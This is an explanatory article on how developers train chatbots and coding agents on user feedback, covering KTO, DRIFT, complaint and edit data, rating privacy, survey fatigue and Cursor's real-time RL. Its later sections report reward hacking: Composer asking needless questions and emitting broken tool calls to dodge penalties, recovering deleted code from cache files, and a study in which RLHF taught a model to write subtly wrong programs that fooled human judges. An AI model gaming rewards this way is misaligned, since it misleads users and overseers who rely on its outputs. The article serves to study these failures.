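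A developer can recover some of the missing detail with a follow-up question. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two answers and then see plain-language statements of what the system would infer from their choice. They can confirm each statement, which is still a yes-or-no response but concerns a specific reason, or they can edit it. The system uses the edits to adjust its estimate of their preferences. For example, someone who chose a short answer because it was accurate could correct the inference that they like short answers.

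### Methods for single ratings

Standard training on human preferences uses pairs of answers to the same question, but a user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has usually seen only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to learn from single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. The method draws on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

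For a question x and an answer y, the method first calculates how much more likely the answer has become during training:

r = ln[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the probability that the current model writes the answer and π₀ the probability that the starting model would have. It compares r with a reference point z, which estimates how far the model has moved from its starting point in general. The value of the example is

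σ(β(r − z)) for a thumbs-up,

σ(β(z − r)) for a thumbs-down,

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)) and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Training maximises the total. Because of z, the model can't improve its score simply by moving away from its starting point in every direction. It has to make liked answers more likely than answers in general.

The curve also flattens at both ends. With β at 0.1, a liked answer has a value of 0.5 when r equals z and 0.99 when r is 50 above z, so raising r further adds little. When r is 50 below z, the example has less than 3 per cent of the influence it would have if r equalled z. A rating that strongly contradicts the model therefore has almost no effect. This is useful if the user clicked the wrong button, but Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that difficult examples the model needs to learn from may also have little effect.

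*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a related method, BCO. Unlike KTO, it penalises a liked answer by −ln σ(r − δ), where δ is BCO's own reference point, so the examples that contradict the model most influence training most. When Ethayarajh and colleagues made a similar change to KTO, the model's score on a school maths test fell from 53.5 to 42.5 per cent.

KTO can also adjust for unequal numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting the examples so that the desirable ones together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as the undesirable ones. With three thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, each thumbs-down would count two to three times as much as each thumbs-up. They suggest giving undesirable examples even more weight when avoiding harm matters most.

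In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, a method that needs pairs of answers. On one model, it outperformed DPO even with 90 per cent of the desirable examples removed. With only one answer kept per question, the KTO-trained model beat reference answers 63 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for DPO. Each figure had a margin of error of almost four points, so that result shows only that single answers can be about as useful as pairs.

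But the labels in these tests came mostly from datasets of paired comparisons, with the preferred answer relabelled as desirable and the other as undesirable, and none came from users clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Liu and colleagues later tried KTO on praise and complaints that software had detected in two public collections of real chats, LMSYS and WildChat. A weak model, Mistral-7B, improved by more than a trivial amount on three of four comparisons. A stronger model, Vicuna-7B, scored about the same on short questions and worse on long ones.

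The feedback may have been part of the problem. On fully annotated conversations, Liu and colleagues' software found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. Some of the praise was also misleading, because many LMSYS users were trying to talk the chatbot into breaking its rules and thanked it when it did. A model trained to treat every thanked response as a desirable example would learn to break the rules too.

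### Using complaints as bad examples

Complaints are more common than praise in chat logs. In *DRIFT*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used a collection in which GPT-4 had judged users dissatisfied in 12 per cent of conversations and satisfied in 5 per cent. They treated each answer that drew a complaint as the worse half of a pair. For the better half, they prompted the model in training with the complaint and an instruction to improve, and it wrote a new answer. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, then had the updated model write new answers for the next round.

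Writing fresh answers each time addresses a weakness of training a model on pairs of its own answers. As the model improves, the two answers in a pair can become so similar that comparing them teaches it little. A real failure gives the model a fixed example to move away from. However, the method relies on the new answer being better often enough, and nobody checks that it is.

After two rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users. Two competing methods either lowered the score or barely raised it. On AlpacaEval, which uses a language model to compare answers, the win rate rose from 37.7 to 46.6 per cent, but after correcting for that model's bias towards longer answers, it rose only from 39.7 to 42.7 per cent. A warm-up on 491 complaints that had led to a satisfactory answer had already raised the corrected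 rate to 42.1 per cent.

It is also unclear how much the real complaints contributed. When Wang and colleagues hid the complaint from the model writing the new answer, the results were only slightly worse. When they replaced the complaints with answers that GPT-4 had scored poorly, WildBench scores improved about as much as they had with the real complaints. The rejected answers came from ChatGPT and the preferred answers from the model being trained, so the model may also have learned differences between the two that were unrelated to users' dissatisfaction. DRIFT gives stronger evidence that a developer can train a model without collecting praise, and weaker evidence that complaints are an especially good source of bad examples.

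### Does the content of a complaint help?

A comment should help most when the model almost never succeeds. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) estimates that if one attempt in 1,000 earns a reward, finding even one direction for improvement can take around 1,000 attempts. A written criticism gives the model something to learn from each time it fails. The paper's method trains the model to predict the criticism as well as to earn the reward.

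Liu and colleagues tested whether comments from real users are useful in training. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write replacements for answers that users had complained about. They gave it the original answer and the complaint in one condition, and only the user's question in the other. They then trained two smaller models to produce these replacements and tested them on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by researchers, and on WildBench.

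| Chats used | Model trained | MT-Bench, complaint unseen | MT-Bench, complaint seen | WildBench, complaint unseen | WildBench, complaint seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS | Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat | Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat | Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the long ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in September 2026. Besides the planted errors, they tested 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Giving the models the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 per cent for the large model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the small one.

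They also argue that earlier work missed the benefit because AI judges failed to recognise it. In real conversations where only the revision that used the complaint solved the problem, the judge preferred it 34 per cent of the time for the large model and 54 per cent for the small one. The rest of the time, it chose the revision that had not solved the problem or called a tie. Revisions made without feedback changed style more often than substance, and the judge seemed to favour that kind of polish.

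The two results conflict less than they appear to. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a complaint helps a model repair the answer it refers to. Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps a model answer other people's questions, when there is no complaint to read. Suppose a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan. Revising the recipe is clearly right, but the training example pairs the original question with the revised answer, so it teaches the model to give a vegan recipe to anyone who asks for pasta.

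Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess unstated wishes may make a model worse at following detailed instructions. This fits their results, because WildBench questions are on average more than five times as long as MT-Bench questions and give more detail about what the user wants. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had removed requests like the vegan one. Their software classified only 48 per cent of complaints as containing a lesson for everyone asking the same question.

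There is still disagreement about the judges. Liu and colleagues also compared the replacement answers directly, using a reward model. Even when the reward model was given the complaint, it scored the answer that used the complaint higher only 48 per cent of the time in LMSYS and 44 per cent in WildChat. A judge that overlooks corrections could explain that result. It is a weaker explanation for the benchmark results, because the same GPT-4 judge, with the same instructions, found gains on one test and losses of up to 20 points on the other. To produce losses that large, the judge would have had to rate worse answers higher, not just overlook improvements.

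The evidence from real conversations is also less reliable than the evidence from planted errors. When people checked the software's decisions about which problems had been fixed, agreement beyond chance was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real complaints, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The annotators also said they couldn't be sure the revisions hadn't introduced new faults. Comments clearly help a model fix a known error, but whether they improve its later answers depends on which comments it learns from.

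### Separating corrections from preferences

A single message can contain more than one kind of feedback. Someone told to use hot water and vinegar to get wine out of wool might reply, "Hot water shrinks wool. I don't have any vinegar. Can you recommend a film?" The first point applies to everyone who asks the question, the second only to this user, and the third isn't about the answer.

In August 2026, Li, Pan and colleagues had a model split feedback messages into parts (*Different Feedback, Different Updates*). A part is a "Fix" if every good answer to the original question would have to satisfy it, a "Spec" if it expresses an optional preference, and "Null" if it gives no reliable guidance. In real feedback, one of their models classified 19 per cent of the parts as Fix, 43 per cent as Spec and 38 per cent as Null. By that count, less than a fifth of the parts should change how the model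 answers everybody.

Fixes and Specs train different parts of the system, and Null parts train nothing. For a Fix, one copy of the model reads the correction and goes through the original answer word by word, estimating what should come next. A second copy learns to make the same estimates without seeing the correction, so the correction becomes part of its normal behaviour. A Spec trains a separate component to read a question and a draft answer and decide whether to leave the draft alone or suggest a refinement.

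On tasks with simulated users, this method raised one model's average score from 49.2 to 55.9 and another's from 49.8 to 53.2. Learning from each message as a whole gave 49.6 and 48.7, so it hardly helped the first model and made the second slightly worse. With real feedback, the second model's score rose from 65.9 to 69.7 on a test of following exact instructions and from 63.8 to 66.4 on AlpacaEval. Its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

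The second component had to be taught when not to intervene. When its training included no examples of drafts it should leave alone, the score on exact instructions fell to 57.6, well below the level before any training. When Li and colleagues instead trained the model's normal behaviour on both Fix and Spec parts, most of the AlpacaEval gain disappeared. This supports the explanation that personal preferences do damage when a model applies them to everyone.

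An AI annotator judged whether feedback from simulated and real users was relevant, specific, helpful in diagnosing the problem and possible to act on. It found feedback with all four qualities in 97 per cent of the simulated tasks but only 50 per cent of the real ones. Comparing similar kinds of task barely narrowed the gap. Experiments with simulated users are therefore likely to overestimate what a developer can learn from real users' comments.

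### Learning from edits

When a programmer rejects a code suggestion, the model's developer learns one thing the model should not write. If the programmer then writes the right line, the developer also has an example for the model to imitate. If the model had assigned equal probability to that line and 999 others, seeing it provides about 10 bits of information, compared with at most 1 for the rejection.

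*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes using edits of this kind to train the code-completion model in Tencent's CodeBuddy. When the model receives a request, the system records the code immediately before and after the cursor, then tracks what appears between them until the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The system treats whatever is there at that point as the correct completion, whether the programmer accepted a suggestion, changed it or typed everything by hand.

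Programmers often write much more in the gap than a single suggestion should contain, so another language model cuts the text down to the next logical unit. Further checks remove broken code, passwords and malicious patterns. Some examples have an empty completion, to teach the model when to suggest nothing. With 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best. Too many empty ones made the model suggest code too rarely.

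Over five months, as Dong and colleagues refined this process, the acceptance rate among Tencent Cloud's programmers rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent. Among outside users, it rose from 25.0 to 37.6 per cent, so the model had learned more than the habits of one company. The share of all code that came from the model rose less, from 35.2 to 38.3 per cent at Tencent Cloud. Some of the rise in acceptance may therefore reflect better selection of when to make a suggestion, as with Cursor. The monthly figures compare successive versions without randomisation, so other changes over the period could also have contributed.

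Edits also contain irrelevant information, such as a programmer's taste in variable names. Dong and colleagues gave less weight to edits that were very improbable under the model. These edits contained the most information in the log when measured in bits, but they often came from pasting in large blocks of code.

An edit also shows only what the programmer was willing to leave in place. Dong and colleagues warn that the edited code may be a temporary compromise, such as a quick workaround before a deadline, and that this will matter more as the model improves. A model that already writes better code than the workaround would get worse by imitating it. The method is also harder to apply when users have no reason to finish the work where the product can record it. A programmer has to make the code run, but someone who receives poor laundry advice has no reason to rewrite it.

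## What giving feedback costs users

A developer can learn more from a comment than from a thumbs-up, but a comment takes the user longer to write. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get wine out of a jumper, and a box appears asking whether the answer was helpful and why. Reading the box takes time and interrupts them while they are trying to treat the stain. To answer well, they would have to judge advice about something they didn't know how to do. If they answer, they may also be sharing the whole conversation with the developer.

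The burden of giving feedback falls on users, while much of the benefit goes to the developer and other users. Google PAIR warns that people who see no benefit may skip the request or, if they can't skip it, give a meaningless answer. Some who think only the developer gains may give bad feedback on purpose.

### What a rating shares

OpenAI trains on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out. Even then, if the user rates an answer, the company may train on the entire conversation, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user rates one of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company removes the link to the user's ID before using the conversation for purposes such as research and training.

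When Gemini users turn off the Keep Activity setting, Google normally keeps their chats for 72 hours and doesn't train on them. But if they then submit feedback, such as a rating, Google also collects their last 24 hours of chats, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Human reviewers read this material, and Google can train on it.

These were the terms in the second half of 2026:

| Chatbot | What the company can use after a rating | How long it keeps this |
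|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training | Until the user deletes the chat, plus up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Claude | The entire conversation, including attached content and preferences | Up to 5 years |
| Gemini, with Keep Activity off | The last 24 hours of chats, including uploads and data from connected apps | Up to 3 years |

The retention period for ChatGPT is the general one for saved chats, taken from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It doesn't apply to chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account, so deleting a chat may not withdraw a rating the user regrets.

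Suppose a user discusses a custody dispute with a chatbot and then asks how to wash a jumper in the same conversation. If they give the laundry advice a thumbs-up, they also share what they said about the dispute. Users who know this have a reason to rate only conversations they don't mind sharing, which adds to non-response bias.

### Who rates ChatGPT's answers

In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. At some point, 76 per cent had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down, 63 per cent had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and only 29 per cent had written a comment. Among those who used the thumbs, 53 per cent said they did so at least half the times they used ChatGPT. The figure for comments was 26 per cent.

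These numbers are far higher than the 0.6 per cent of answers that developers rated in Google's code editor. One reason is that the survey counts anyone who has clicked once as a rater, however many answers they ignored. Another is how Cooper and Zafiroglu recruited participants. They advertised on social media and on forums for active ChatGPT users, and recruited others through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. They screened the Prolific users with questions about chatbot use and feedback. They point out that the sample doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general, or even those who give feedback.

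The survey is more useful for explaining why people don't give feedback. Of the 78 respondents who gave a reason:

- 27 hadn't known they could;
- 21 lacked the time or interest;
- 17 were satisfied and saw no need;
- 7 weren't sure how;
- 1 was dissatisfied but thought feedback wouldn't help;
- 5 had other reasons.

Nearly half of this small group didn't know about the feature or didn't know how to use it, so a clearer button might have helped them more than a quicker one. Few of them said frustration was why they gave no feedback, but a survey of current users is likely to miss people who had given up on ChatGPT.

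Among people who had given feedback, 95 per cent found it easy. Cooper and Zafiroglu criticise the interface for inviting little beyond quick, individual judgements about performance. People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, and raising a social or ethical concern was the least common of the listed motives. Users couldn't change a rating after submitting it, so someone who approved of laundry advice before doing the wash couldn't correct the rating afterwards.

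Only 11 per cent of people who had written comments recalled hearing back from OpenAI. Google PAIR advises showing people what their feedback changed, because they are then more likely to give feedback again. The developer of a running app can promise a user that the next route won't include hills, but a chatbot developer who combines millions of ratings can rarely promise one user anything so specific.

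By May 2024, OpenAI had replaced the comment box that followed a thumbs-down with a list of categories. Picking a category takes less effort than writing a sentence, but users can't use it to describe a problem that isn't on the list.

### Repeated requests

The best evidence that requests wear people out comes from surveys of students. *Multiple Surveys of Students and Survey Fatigue* (Porter, Whitcomb and Weitzer, 2004) reports two randomised experiments at a liberal arts college. In the first, the researchers sent a survey to all 649 final-year students, half of whom had just received a different seven-page questionnaire. Of the students who had received the earlier questionnaire, 57 per cent responded, compared with 67 per cent of the others.

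The second experiment divided 576 first-year students into four equal groups. The college surveyed three of the groups about its dining services. The response rate was 68 per cent in the group that had received no earlier survey that year, 58 per cent in the group that had received one and 46 per cent in the group that had received two.

The type of survey mattered as well as the number. In March, all four groups received another survey. The response rate was 60 per cent among students with no earlier survey and 63 per cent among those who had received only the short one about food. It was 47 per cent in both of the other groups, which had also received a long, intrusive survey about alcohol and drugs. One unpleasant request may therefore reduce later responses more than several short, relevant ones. Earlier research that Porter and colleagues reviewed had mixed results, and one study of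 farm surveys found no link between past requests and response.

No survey in the second experiment had a response rate below 44 per cent, which Porter and colleagues attribute to a "hard core" of people who keep answering. A developer who relies on such a group can misread a change in who responds as a change in the product. Suppose a chatbot fails 10 per cent of users, and at first 10 per cent of both satisfied and dissatisfied users answer a survey. After months of requests, satisfied users' response rate falls to 6 per cent, while dissatisfied users still answer at the old rate. The measured failure rate is now

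(0.10 × 0.10) / (0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.06) = 15.6 per cent,

although the chatbot hasn't changed.

Experience sampling, in which people answer short questionnaires several times a day, is closer to a product that keeps asking for ratings. Hasselhorn, Ottenstein and Lischetzke (2021), in *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, randomly assigned 313 students to receive three or nine questionnaires a day for a week. Those who received nine rated the study as more of a burden, at 2.56 on a seven-point scale compared with 2.01. But they completed 68 per cent of the questionnaires, compared with 71 per cent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five earlier experiments also found that asking more often didn't reduce the share of questionnaires people completed.

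Payment may explain why participants kept answering. Students received €15 if they answered at least half of the questionnaires, and could win another €25 if they answered 80 per cent. Chatbot users usually have no such incentive.

Answers can also change while the response rate stays steady. In a second experiment, Hasselhorn and colleagues gave 282 students either 33 or 82 questions three times a day for two weeks. The longer questionnaire didn't lower the response rate or increase the reported burden, but students who received it reported less variation in their mood. The researchers had predicted this, reasoning that tired people give less nuanced answers.

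*Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collects further signs of declining effort. Among 706 adults who received up to 42 questionnaires in a week, the average time to complete one fell by 32 per cent. Practice could explain much of that, since most of the fall came within the first nine questionnaires. But in another study, the share of answers too fast to be careful rose from 3 to 8 per cent over 49 questionnaires. Stone and colleagues stress that such changes can happen, without claiming that they always do.

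Even a small rise in careless answers can look like a change in quality. Suppose the true failure rate is 10 per cent and careless users click thumbs-up and thumbs-down equally often. If careless answers rise from 3 to 8 per cent of the total, the measured failure rate rises from 11.2 to 13.2 per cent. If careless users instead always click thumbs-up to dismiss the question, the same increase in careless answers lowers the measured rate from 9.7 to 9.2 per cent.

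### Simpler questions

A developer can also make each answer easier to give. In 2017, Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with thumbs-up and thumbs-down. According to Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, ratings activity tripled (a 200 per cent increase) in tests. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, reports that a 2016 test involved hundreds of thousands of users.

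A thumbs rating on Netflix carries at most 1 bit of information, compared with 2.3 for a star rating. Three times as many ratings would more than make up for the loss, giving up to 3 bits for every 2.3 before. But What's on Netflix's *Why Netflix Removed Its 5-Star Ratings* quotes Gibson Biddle, a former product manager at the company, as saying that thumbs collected only twice as many ratings. That would give at most 2 bits for every 2.3 before. Neither figure shows whether more people gave ratings or the same people gave more.

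Biddle attributes the increase to people no longer having to think too much about whether to give three, four or five stars. Netflix emphasises that members were used to shopping sites, where stars contribute to a public average, and didn't realise that stars on Netflix shaped their own recommendations. They did understand that a thumb would teach the system their tastes. The increase may therefore come from a clearer benefit as well as a simpler choice, and a chatbot that adopts thumbs without offering such a benefit might gain less.

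Shortening a long survey has a smaller effect. *Improving college student survey response rates* (2026) describes an experiment with 62,621 students at 20 American institutions who had ignored an earlier survey. The researchers randomly assigned them the full version, with 109 questions, or one of five short versions, with 14 to 20 questions. Among final-year students, the average response rate was 4.6 per cent for the short versions and 3.0 per cent for the full version. Among first-year students, the rates were 3.8 and 3.3 per cent.

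The long version still collected more answers in total. If everyone who responded finished, 1,000 invitations to final-year students would produce about 3,300 answers from the long version and 800 from a short one. The short versions drew responses from more people but asked each person fewer questions. A chatbot developer could similarly ask one user whether an answer worked and another whether it was clear, but would then not know how the two judgements relate.

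### Whom to ask and how often

In a design guideline, Microsoft recommends asking for feedback only occasionally, on selected outputs. The product team should decide how often to ask, and whether to ask everyone or groups of users in rotation. Microsoft warns against interrupting people at bad moments, such as when they are driving, and against choosing whom to ask in a way that biases the data. It also notes that people with moderate views may not respond.

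Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 sessions a day and asks in a random 1 per cent of them whether the answer worked. If 10 per cent of the 10,000 users respond, the developer gets 1,000 answers a day. With a failure rate of 10 per cent, the standard error, which measures the typical random error in the estimate, is

√(0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.95 percentage points.

After a week, with 7,000 answers, the standard error falls to 0.36 percentage points. The developer would usually detect a rise from 10 to 11.5 per cent from one week to the next. If the developer compared single days, the rise would have to be about 4 points to be detected as reliably.

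This is enough to notice when a new version is clearly worse, and it takes little of users' time. If dismissing the question takes two seconds and answering it takes ten, the requests take about eight hours a day across all users. Asking in every session would take nearly 800 hours a day and would reduce the standard error only tenfold, even if the response rate did not fall.

The standard error doesn't account for non-response bias, which can be much larger. If the chatbot failed 15 per cent of the users who didn't respond, the true failure rate would be 14.5 per cent.

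Rare failures are also beyond the reach of such a small sample:

| Failure rate | Sessions affected per day | Expected reports per week | Chance of no reports in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100,000 | 700 | about 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 7 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.07 | 93% |

The table assumes that affected users notice the failure and respond as often as everyone else. Even if they do, a week with no reports only rules out failure rates above about 3 in 7,000 (at 95 per cent confidence). Up to around 430 sessions a day could still contain the failure, which is far too many to miss if it is dangerous medical advice.

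A permanent feedback button is better than a random sample for finding rare failures because it is available in every session. If 2 per cent of users affected by a 1-in-10,000 failure clicked it, the developer would receive 14 reports a week instead of 0.7. The developer would still need the random sample to estimate how common the failure was. For a known rare topic, the developer can ask for feedback in a larger share of the sessions on that topic and reweight the answers. If one session in 1,000 is about laundry, asking in every laundry session would produce about 100 answers a day instead of one.

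Asking for feedback in a random 1% of sessions spreads the requests unevenly among users. Someone with one session a day gets a request every 100 days on average, while someone with ten sessions a day gets one every ten days. Even among people with one session a day, about 3.6% would get two or more requests in a given 30-day period.

A developer can limit how often each user is asked for feedback by rotating the sample. The developer divides users into 100 groups and asks one group each day, once per person, so nobody gets a second request for 100 days. Heavy users then supply no more answers than anyone else. To estimate the failure rate per session, the developer can ask each person about one randomly chosen session from that day and weight the answer by how many sessions the person had that day.

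### Recording behaviour instead

Users spend no time giving implicit feedback. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Netflix had found little correlation between how people rated programmes and what they watched. Todd Yellin, then the company's vice president of product, said behaviour had become the more important signal.

Recording what users do provides far more data than asking them for feedback, though the data are harder to interpret. If a chatbot recorded whether users rephrased their request in each of a day's 1,000,000 sessions, and 10 per cent did, the standard error of that rate would be 0.03 percentage points.

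Users still give up some privacy when a product logs their behavior. They may not notice, because logging runs in the background, whereas clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down is deliberate. Google PAIR advises developers to tell users what they record, get permission in advance and let people opt out.

Users who refuse logging can bias the logs, just as users who don't leave ratings bias the ratings. Suppose a quarter of users refuse, mostly because they discuss health or relationships, and the chatbot fails them 16 per cent of the time and everyone else 8 per cent of the time. The true failure rate is 10 per cent, but the rate in the logs is 8 per cent. A model trained on those logs also has fewer examples of the topics where it performs worst.

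OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* repeats the exception for rated conversations. This exception adds another distortion, because OpenAI can train on few conversations from people who have opted out except the ones they rated, and people probably rate the answers they feel strongly about.

People might also behave differently when they know they are being measured, an effect psychologists call reactivity. Stone and colleagues note that some health programmes use it deliberately, by having people record their physical activity so that they exercise more. But they found very few studies of how the effect develops with repeated measurement, and their evidence concerns people who fill in questionnaires. Background logging is easier to forget, so its effect may be weaker. Still, a user who knows that the developer keeps conversations might leave out a medical detail, get a worse answer and then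 rephrase the question, which the log would record as the chatbot's failure.

A developer could test whether awareness of logging changes users' behavior by showing a reminder to a random half of those who have agreed to logging. If that half then copied fewer answers or wrote shorter messages than the other half, the reminder would have changed the signal. But the comparison would miss any change the original consent notice had already caused in both halves.

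## How product teams trade these properties off

No common signal does well on all four properties. The table gives rough ratings for six signals, though these would vary somewhat by product.

| Signal | Timeliness | Honesty | Sufficiency | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Mixed: immediate, but often before the outcome | Poor: few users click, and some reward flattery | Poor: at most one bit about a whole answer | Mixed: quick to give, but most users don't bother |
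| Accepted suggestion | Mixed: immediate, but usually before the code has run | Mixed: users need working code but may barely read it | Good for one line, poor for a large change | Good while users keep reading |
| Retained edit | Good: the developer can choose when to check | Fairly good: users have worked with the result, but may keep a quick workaround | Good: shows what should have been there | Good: takes no extra effort |
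| Follow-up message | Mixed: arrives within minutes, sometimes before the outcome | Mixed: satisfied users leave silently, and polite ones give thanks for failures | Good if it names the fault | Good: part of normal use |
| Delayed survey | Good for judging outcomes, poor for frequent updates | Mixed: users know the outcome, but few reply | Mixed: depends on the questions | Poor if frequent |
| Expert audit | Poor for frequent updates | Good if the sample is random and the experts know what users want | Good: experts can give reasons | Poor: expensive |

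Developers have to wait to learn how things turned out, and by then the model may have changed. If they also want reasons, someone has to put in more effort to provide them. An expert who needs 15 minutes to check an answer would need 125 hours to check 500, whereas Cursor collects users' accept-or-reject decisions on suggestions from its Tab model, which handles over 400 million requests a day.

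Retained edits do best in the table, but they exist only where users finish their work inside the product.

Many teams therefore combine signals. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two that Cursor uses to judge its coding agent. The first is the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's code still in the user's project after fixed intervals. For the second, Cursor uses a language model to read the user's replies. Moving on to the next feature counts as a sign of success, and pasting in an error report counts as a sign of failure. According to *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain), the company looks for consistent movement across several such proxies and doesn't optimise any single one.

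Combining proxies helps most when they fail for different reasons. Keeping the code and moving on to the next feature both count as signs of success, but both are misleading when the user has overlooked a bug.

### A new Composer every five hours

Composer is Cursor's coding model, which reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how Cursor trains it on users' reactions. The company also trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but a simulation can imitate a computer much more accurately than it can imitate the person using it.

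Cursor starts each training cycle with billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from conversations with the current version of its model. It turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests. If the tests show no significant decline, it releases the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, and users typically respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so the data stay almost entirely on-policy, meaning they come from the same version of the model that is being updated. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

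An A/B test of Composer 1.5 gave these results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small, and Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error. Shorter waits may explain some of the drop in complaints. The measures may overlap with the training reward, which Cursor also builds from users' responses.

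Edit persistence can also rise when the agent becomes less useful. Suppose users keep 90 per cent of its edits on 70 easy tasks and 40 per cent on 30 risky ones, or 75 edits out of 100. If the agent asks a question instead of making an edit on half the risky tasks, users keep 69 edits out of 85. Persistence rises from 75 to 81 per cent, although the agent has completed less work.

Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of writing code. Because of a quirk in the reward, Composer always had an incentive to ask more questions, and without a correction the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

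An earlier loophole involved tool calls, the instructions an agent sends to other software, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Suppose a success earns 1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 30 per cent chance of success, a proper attempt earns on average

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × (−1) = −0.40,

while a discarded example in effect earns 0. Training on the failures makes proper attempts at hard tasks less likely, so broken calls become more likely by comparison. Composer came to produce broken calls on tasks it would probably have failed. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. With a reward of −1 for a broken call, even an attempt with a small chance of success does better.

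The questions were harder to deal with because some were useful. If Cursor had penalised every question, it would have taught Composer to edit code before finding out what the user wanted.

Both problems came from the way Cursor converted behaviour into rewards, not from users giving false feedback. The model could avoid a bad score by producing something the reward didn't cover.

### Fewer verdicts on longer tasks

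Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for hours in the background, with users returning only occasionally. They predict that feedback will become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result rather than individual edits.

Less frequent feedback makes a five-hour release cycle harder to sustain. Suppose users start tasks at a steady rate and each version is in use for five hours. If verdicts take one hour, 80 per cent arrive while the version they judge is still in use. If they take four hours, only 20 per cent do. Cursor would then have to release less often or train more on reactions to old versions.

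A verdict on a finished task can also make clear whether the agent failed but not where it went wrong. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes this problem for tasks that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Among hundreds of valid tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely changes the final reward.

Cursor adds a hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point where the agent went wrong, and trains the model to respond at that step as if it had seen the hint. Li, Pan and colleagues use users' corrections in much the same way, but Cursor writes the hint itself, so its detail doesn't come from the user's judgment.

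### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on real use, but easier to catch. In a simulation, they say, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users need working code, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but reward hacking arises when the reward fails to capture this.

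Cursor's examples give the claim limited support. A user would notice an agent that kept asking needless questions, but Cursor credits its monitoring, not user complaints, with catching the problem. Monitoring also works in simulations. During Composer 2.5's training, the model was supposed to rebuild features deleted from a program. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it reconstructed part of a library from compiled code. Cursor found both workarounds with automated monitoring tools.

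Some hacks also get past people who are trying to find them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) hired ten students with programming experience to judge whether programs were correct. The students had ten minutes for each program, could run it and write their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. They mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to pass the two simplest tests for each problem.

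After the model was trained, the students' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, but hardly any more of the programs were correct. The students' error rate in judging the programs rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent. The model had learned to write programs that were harder to read and that passed the students' tests despite being partly wrong.

Cursor's users have more chance to discover a fault than the students, who didn't have to use the programs afterwards. But the reward can reflect only the faults that users discover before Cursor calculates it. Feedback given within an hour may be more like a ten-minute inspection than months of use.

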